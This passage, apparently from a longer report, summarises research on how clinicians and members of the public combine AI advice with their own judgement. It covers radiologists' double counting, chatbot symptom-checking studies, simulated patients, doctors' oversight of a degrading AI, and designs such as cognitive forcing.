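Comparing people with an ideal user can also help identify which mistake people make when they combine evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) did this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The study first circulated in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

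Radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

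The team used three designs because no single one could rule out every side effect of repeated readings. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The comparison with an ideal user requires the same person to judge the same case with and without the advice, which the second and third designs provide.

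Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order follow-up tests only for patients they already suspect. The team therefore measured accuracy as agreement with the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists. The main analysis covers two broad abnormalities.

The researchers compared accuracy using the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the abnormality than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

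They did not achieve that gain. With the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' view. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' view by 4%. The average for the AI combines opposite effects. Its predictions improved readings when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal user can't do worse on average with extra information, because they can always ignore it.

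### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

Two mistakes could explain this. Radiologists may give the AI's prediction too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues term automation neglect. Or they may treat it as independent of what they have already seen, although both readings come from the same X-ray. To separate the two, the team used a standard model of how people revise probabilities:

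log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. For the ideal user, both weights (b and d) equal 1, and the ratio takes account of what the radiologist already knows. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI. If a ratio that ignores the radiologist's own reading best explains their answers, they are treating evidence they share with the AI as new.

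Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having one. Taken alone, this prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.9. But a radiologist has already looked at the same X-ray and estimated 60%. If the AI usually gives a figure well above 30% when radiologists are that suspicious, its 30% is reassuring, and the right combined estimate might be 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence would instead raise the estimate, to 85% if both weights are 1.

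Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI while giving full weight to one's own evidence never makes a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. The person moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the ideal user would also have made any change of mind that results. Treating shared evidence as new can push people too far or, as in the example, in the wrong direction. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

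The best-fitting model included both mistakes, with weights of b = 0.26 for the AI and d = 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. It fitted much better than versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. A further check used the 23% of readings in which the AI's prediction pointed one way by itself and the other way once combined with the radiologist's reading. Without double counting, the AI should have improved these readings, but they got worse.

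The mistakes can partly offset each other. With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example ends at 67% instead of 85%, so getting radiologists to trust the AI more would move this one further from the correct 50%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct both errors, it is better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. For one of the abnormalities, they calculated the best way to allocate patients based on the AI's prediction. Under that allocation, radiologists read only about half of the cases even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and they read most of those without seeing the prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would have been assigned to a radiologist who could see the prediction.

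### Later evidence on the two mistakes

The same two errors have since appeared in an experiment that controlled the evidence exactly. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result and estimated again. The result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, for some physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for others. Both tests detected 80% of infections and gave a negative result for 60% of patients without one, so a positive result should double the odds of infection (0.8 ÷ 0.4) and a negative one should cut them to a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

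The physicians changed their estimates by 18 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an equally accurate AI result. These averages combine very different responses. About a third of the physicians in the AI group hardly changed their estimates, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Those who used the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they gave too little weight to its negative results. This matters for treatment because physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

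In a second stage, every physician saw both results. Half learned that the AI had already used the dipstick, with a reminder on every screen, and the others learned that it had not. The first group should have moved about 7 points less, since the dipstick added little new information for them, but the two groups moved by almost the same amount. A line in the user manual is unlikely to stop double counting if a reminder on every screen doesn't.

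*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. This depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, people gain even from a weak AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. An AI that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist could plausibly fall in the range where assistance does harm.

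*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined which radiologists gain from the AI by reanalysing the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Yu and colleagues (2024) had studied 140 of these radiologists and found that unaided performance didn't consistently predict how much they benefited. Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. With the other trait held equal, radiologists gained more if they were less accurate or better calibrated, by 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation respectively. These differences are modest and are correlations, but they fit the idea that using advice well requires knowing when one's own judgement is weak.

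The weight people give to an AI may also change with experience, which a short experiment can't capture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. In the framework's terms, this is a rise in reliance, but it does not show whether the radiologists became better at recognising the AI's false alarms.

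### What an auditor needs for the comparison

The method requires a standard of truth, and the available one may be imperfect. If the specialists in the radiology study tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, a radiologist who rightly disagreed with both would appear to be wrong. The study's main results held under several other ways of building the standard. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the accuracy of each signal themselves, which is possible only with invented cases.

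Like RAIR and RSR, the method needs the person's initial judgement on each case. Someone who never looks at the advice or never thinks about the case distorts the reliance level.

The comparison also needs a payoff rule, which sets how many points each kind of error loses. So far, Teams A and B have lost one point for any mistake. Suppose that in all 34 disagreements the AI reported a lesion and the person did not. On the 14 blurred scans, following the AI would cause 10 false alarms, and following the person would miss 4 lesions. If a missed lesion is twice as bad as a false alarm, roughly the ratio that Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' recommendations, following the AI loses 10 points and following the person loses 8, so the ideal user still follows the person. If a missed lesion is four times as bad, the losses are 10 and 16. The ideal user then follows the AI on every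 scan, as Team A does, and Team A's reliance loss disappears. An auditor who picks the payoff rule after seeing the data could therefore make either team look good.

The method also does not observe how anyone reasoned. Guo and colleagues stress that the ideal user is a benchmark, and that the comparison works even if real people do not think in probabilities. Different reasoning can therefore produce the same loss. A person may follow the AI in the wrong cases because they misjudge its accuracy or because they misjudge their own. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their radiologists combined the evidence badly, or combined it well but had a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Huang and colleagues came closer to an answer by asking the physicians what they had considered. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to mention distrust of the tool or its lack of transparency, while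 those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy and the additional data behind it.

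## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

The AI in the radiology study read the X-ray itself. A chatbot knows only what the user types, and the user may not know which symptoms matter. Even if the chatbot gives a good answer, the user still has to recognise it as good and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much information disappears in each direction. Their randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

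### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what mattered. The three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right next step, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

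Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults took part online. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a next step and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the list of conditions as correct if at least one matched the key.

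They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
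| User chose the right next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Using a chatbot did not improve people's answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions on the doctors' lists. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next. About 43% of all those choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. Even so, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

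### Where the information disappeared

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with users, a loss of 26 points. Users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a further loss of at least 34 points. The model had therefore already mentioned a relevant condition in at least half of the cases where the user's final answer was wrong.

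The ranking of the models also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in the end. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but they show why an auditor can't assume that people using the model with the best answers will be the best informed.

To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user left necessary information out of the first message. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, some in reply to the model's questions and others unprompted. One user whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

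The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. Two users described similar symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a strong warning sign, so the first user's omission may explain part of the difference. A chatbot could have caught the omission by asking how the headache began.

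The second loss happened after the model had answered. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely able to tell which ones were correct.

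The scoring rule exaggerates this loss somewhat. Because one match was enough, a user who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69% without understanding any of them. A user who named only the most likely condition was more likely to be marked wrong. The next-step question does not have this problem, and the gap between the models alone (56.3% on average) and their users was much smaller on that question. But the models' advice on the next step was often wrong, so many users would still have answered incorrectly even if they had passed it on exactly.

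Each of these measures suggests a different change to the chatbot, although the study did not test any of them:

| Measure | Result | Likely failure | Possible design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages that left out needed information | 16 of 30 | Users don't know what matters | Ask questions before giving advice |
| Users with incomplete first messages who added symptoms later | 7 of 16 | The conversation ends too early | Keep asking until the key facts are clear |
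| Suggested conditions that were correct | 34.0% | The list contains too many wrong candidates | Rank the conditions and ask what would rule each one out |
| Conditions in users' final lists that were correct | 38.7% | Users can't tell which suggestions fit | Explain which symptoms support each condition |
| Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation, then in the final answer | 69%, then under 34.5% | The answer doesn't reach the user's decision | End with a short summary and a clear next step |

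Participants did not record a first guess before opening the chatbot, so the study can't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. The comparison with the control group shows only the average effect of having a chatbot.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' side of the conversation. Two experts rated 12 of the longest conversations from the same study, using a scale developed for medical school admissions. The models were generally polite but poor at structuring the conversation, and they rarely asked targeted questions. In one conversation, a model first described abdominal pain and vomiting as probably short-lived. When the user added that it had been going on for months, the model called it a cause for concern. The user then asked twice how urgent it was, and the model replied both times that it could find no information. These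 examples illustrate how the exchange can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because long conversations may have more problems than most.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Testing a chatbot on more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers more often give the model exam questions or have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods to see whether either would have predicted their results.

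The exam consisted of 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The researchers compared each model's exam score on a topic with its users' scores on the matching scenario, once for naming conditions and once for choosing the next step. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, since there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about brain bleeds, but it can't explain such large gaps between the scores. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it skips both steps at which users lost information.

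GPT-4o played the simulated patients, who did have to hold a conversation. It was given a scenario and told to speak like a layperson, and it consulted one of the three models before answering the two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time. They did much better than real people on the first task and clearly better on the second.

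A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hardest for real users. To check this, Bean and colleagues regressed real users' scores on simulated users' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users did too, and a slope of 0 would mean the scores were unrelated.

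| Slope (with margin of error) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Naming a relevant condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model, but all six exclude a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the simulation did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard. The results for the next step are compatible with a weak relationship, at least for GPT-4o.

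Simulated users were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. Real users given the same scenario and model disagreed with each other. A developer who relied on the simulation would conclude that a scenario was safe or unsafe, when it was safe for some people and not for others.

This may be because simulated patients differ from real ones. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated patients tend to be polite, structured and medically coherent, whereas real patients speak in fragments and vary a great deal. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared several newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people trained to play patients. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but still differed in conversational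 style and emotional expression. Besides sounding like patients, simulations have to make the decisions that people make, and developers can check this only by running the same task with people. The simulated analysts that some researchers use to test interaction measures need the same check.

Simulated patients are still useful for finding failures in the chatbot's own behaviour, which don't depend on how a person interprets its replies. For example, simulated conversations can show that a chatbot never asks about medication, without the expense of recruiting people.

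### How far the results apply to real patients

Participants in Bean's study were not ill, so they lacked the worry of someone in pain, who might read an answer more carefully or give up on it sooner. They also couldn't check their own bodies if the chatbot asked about something the scenario didn't cover. But they had an advantage over real patients, because the scenario gave them all the important facts. These differences work in opposite directions, so the 34.5% is not an estimate of how often patients at home would identify their condition.

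The transcript findings are also less precise than the main results. Of the 30 first messages, 16 were incomplete (95% CI about 36% to 70%), and 7 of the 16 users who sent them added symptoms later (95% CI about 23% to 67%). The transcripts show that users often leave out information, but the rate could be quite different in another sample.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones answer medical questions more accurately. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 real patient consultations that included follow-up questions, and scored models' replies against doctors' answers. GPT-5 was fully correct 41.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o. The share of wrong answers barely changed (11.3% and 11.7%), so most of the improvement came from completing answers that were partly right. GPT-5's replies averaged 386 words, and the doctors' averaged 62. Longer replies may contain more of the right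 information, but they give users more to sort through, which people in Bean's study already found difficult.

Newer models are still sensitive to how a case is presented. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six recent models the same cases in several formats. On four clear emergencies, the models underrated the urgency in 16.7% to 50.0% of replies, depending on the format. When a description contained little information, everyday wording made the models more likely to underrate the urgency. Four cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but many users do write sparse, informal descriptions.

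### Chatbots that question the user first

Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether current chatbots do the same in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they ran four scripted cases on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case opened with a vague message, such as a misspelled complaint of vomiting and possible food poisoning, and revealed the danger later. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening.

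In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Many of these replies also asked questions, but a user reassured by the advice might have stopped reading before reaching them. The researchers then added a short instruction to ask questions first, correct unsafe plans and finish with a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 combinations produced early self-care advice, and 10 produced a structured summary, up from none.

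The instruction did less to get the models to ask the right question. In the vomiting case, one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, up from none. Hua and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. They ran each case once per condition, so the counts are illustrative and don't estimate error rates.

*AIPatient Arena* by Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between asking questions fluently and asking useful ones. It tested 12 models on simulated patients built from hospital records. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for questioning skill but 2.48 for covering the relevant information, and it did not ask about past medical history in 93% of cases. An auditor who counted questions would therefore have rated it highly. A safer method is to list the facts that would change the advice in each case and count how many the chatbot obtained.

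The strongest evidence that questioning helps comes from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) at Google randomly assigned users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. Two asked about standard topics from medical interviews, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. The other two chose their own questions. All five listed possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional.

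Each of the four questioning versions was significantly more accurate than the ordinary chat, by 28% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% for the standard interviews and 72.1% for the versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support the first change in the table above, because the chatbot reached better answers when it had to collect the information.

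But the study measured the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion, so it provides no evidence about the second and larger loss. The lists were compared with diagnoses that participants reported themselves, and only 1,228 people reported one. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation. To compare the versions fairly, an auditor would also want to know how many people abandoned each one, because an interview can't help a user who leaves halfway through.

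Users don't seem to mind answering questions. In an earlier Google experiment, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people tried two chatbots on their own health questions. One asked clarifying questions in 96% of conversations, while the other asked none in 90% of its first replies. Participants found the first chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for future use. Satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions, as the GPT-4o users in Bean's study showed.

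A chatbot can also pass the information to a doctor instead of leaving the patient to interpret it. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in *The Lancet* in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Doctors watched the conversations live and received the transcripts. The chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of the cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or added information in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care. Its design avoids the second loss by giving the final decision to a doctor, but this doesn't help people who are at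 home deciding whether to see one.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The first loss has probably become smaller for chatbots that interview their users, but Hua's results suggest that ordinary chatbots still often give advice too early. There is no comparable evidence on the second loss, since no published study appears to have repeated Bean's comparison with current models and measured what users concluded at the end.

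The closest candidate is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published. Participants used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and the registry entry lists a comparison with "their first guess without any help". With that first guess, which Bean's data lack, the researchers could measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

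Public symptom checkers could supply other parts of the record. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website that offers both a questionnaire and an LLM chat. The logs include the number of questions, the recommended level of care and what users said they intended to do next. An auditor could use them to see how often people planned to follow the advice, but not whether the advice was right. Users also chose between the questionnaire and the chat themselves, so a difference between the two groups might only reflect the kinds of people who chose each one.

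## Doctors working with an AI that gets worse

Team B copes better than Team A with a faulty update only if people keep treating the AI the same way after it gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran an experiment on what doctors do when an AI gets worse while they are using it (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

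### Forty heart sounds

Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The study calls them all physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year. Another 19 were resident doctors, and 11 were more experienced. Before they started, they read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand, so they controlled how often it was wrong:

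| Recordings | AI accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Second 10 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| Third 10 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Last 10 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Each recording came with a visual display of the sound. In the last block, the researchers showed the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording before seeing the recommendation and again afterward. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer, and after every fifth recording they rated their trust in the system.

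Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The recordings probably did not get harder, because one group first answered without the AI, and the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same throughout.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, participants did not beat the AI alone, which would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than unaided doctors. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the AI would therefore conclude that oversight worked best when the AI was failing completely.

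In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so every right answer was an override. Participants overrode the AI on 58% of the recordings and ended up with its wrong answer on the other 42%. Anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall. The mismatched display also makes it hard to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong recommendations. But a simpler experiment also suggests that wrong recommendations make doctors less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very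 experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience made no clear difference in the heart-sound study, but that study included only 11 experienced doctors.

### Noticing that the system has changed

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had got worse.

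These figures measure whether doctors noticed that the AI was getting worse, which accuracy cannot measure. Overriding one recommendation protects one patient, but a doctor who realises that the system is failing can also report it, which protects later patients and those of other doctors. In the last block, participants rejected more than half of the AI's recommendations on average, yet most did not report a decline even when asked. They seem to have treated the errors as separate disagreements.

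The unprompted figure is probably closer to what a hospital would learn by waiting for staff to complain, and the prompted figure to what it would learn from a survey. Both are imprecise because the sample was small (the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 25% and 25% to 52%, respectively). Asking directly about changes may also prompt people to say they saw one. Nobody in the experiment worked with a stable AI, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline that hadn't happened. An auditor could find out by giving some users an unchanged system, and could ask the question at intervals to learn when people notice a decline.

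The ratings may explain why so few people did. On five-point scales, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, earlier than trust did, even though those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI because it had been advertised as 96% accurate.

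Software could count how often the doctor and the AI disagree, without anyone having to interpret the disagreements. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 80% of recordings correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two will disagree on 26 recordings in 100. At 60% accuracy they will disagree on 44, and at 0% on 80. A rise in the count would give the hospital a reason to test the system on cases with known answers, though it wouldn't show whether the AI or the doctor had changed.

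Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes a similar view from the radiologist Paola Clauser, who advises each institution to regularly test its mammography AI on a separate set of cases representing its own patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

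### Why answering first did not help

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can use the advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A doctor may also have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

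Schlicker and colleagues expected that answering first would help participants override the failing AI, but there is no sign that it did. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that answering first did harm, because scores varied so much between people that a 95% interval for the 12.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 27 points, and the groups did about equally well over all four blocks.

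The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

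When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, the results were:

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much better on these meals without the AI. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people performed no better with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment isn't evidence for answering first in particular.

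In the last block of the heart-sound study, participants who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, the same rate as in the forcing designs with the meals. The comparison groups differed, with rates of 64% for the meals and 35% for the heart sounds. An interface can only remove over-reliance that already exists, though the two tasks are too different for the matching 48% figures to mean much.

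The ease of checking may also matter. Anyone who looks at the plate can see that the AI has overlooked the rice. A doctor who listens to a faint murmur again may be no surer than before, and so may have little reason to keep their earlier answer when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagrees. A related result supports this idea. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task.

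*AI Watchdog* also cites a study outside heart sounds, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They failed particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

People who answer first can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight had to give provisional diagnoses first. After seeing the AI's output, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. Final accuracy was almost identical in the two groups (91% and 90%), and both did worse than the AI alone (94%). The contrast with the heart-sound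 study may be partly because the radiologists could leave their answers as they were, whereas the heart-sound participants had to classify every recording again.

The same experiment offers a way to measure the AI's influence when nobody records a first answer. The software displayed a red flag whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who answered first, the jump was 15 points (from 25% to 40%). Since that group hardly changed its answers, most of its jump must reflect real differences between the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the other group are therefore a reasonable estimate of the flag's effect.

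### Five ways to arrange the work

Answering first is only one way to limit the AI's influence. Cabitza and colleagues compared five arrangements, using names from design theory:

- In foreclosure, people decide without AI.
- In traditional support, the AI's advice appears with the case.
- Inhibition puts an obstacle between the person and the advice. In these studies, clinicians had to answer first.
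- In displacement, the clinician never sees the advice. The software compares the clinician's answer with the AI's and accepts it if they match. If they differ, a second clinician's answer decides the case.
- In replacement, the AI decides alone.

The researchers applied these arrangements to the knee scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs) described earlier, and to two other studies. In one, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. In the other, 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos for bleeding and inflammation.

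| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Traditional | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Inhibition | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Replacement | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although its lead over inhibition on the X-rays was too small to be significant. On the ECGs it did worse than the AI alone. Clinicians read 54% of the ECGs correctly without help, so a second clinician was little better than chance at settling a disagreement. The endoscopy comparison is less certain than it looks in the table, because the paper gives the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places.

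The researchers only simulated displacement, by drawing pairs of clinicians at random and combining the answers they had given before seeing any advice. In a real hospital, second readers would soon learn that they received only disputed cases, which might change how they read them. Displacement also needs extra staff time. The clinician and the AI agreed on 68% of the knee scans, so 100 scans would require about 132 readings.

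Hiding the advice does not fully protect patients from a failing AI either. Cabitza and colleagues estimate the accuracy of displacement from the accuracy of the clinicians (H) and of the AI (A), assuming that everyone's errors are independent:

accuracy = H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases in which the first clinician and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right, and the second clinician sides with that one. For clinicians who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

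| AI accuracy | Cases sent to a second clinician | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 93% |
| 60% | 44% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 64% |

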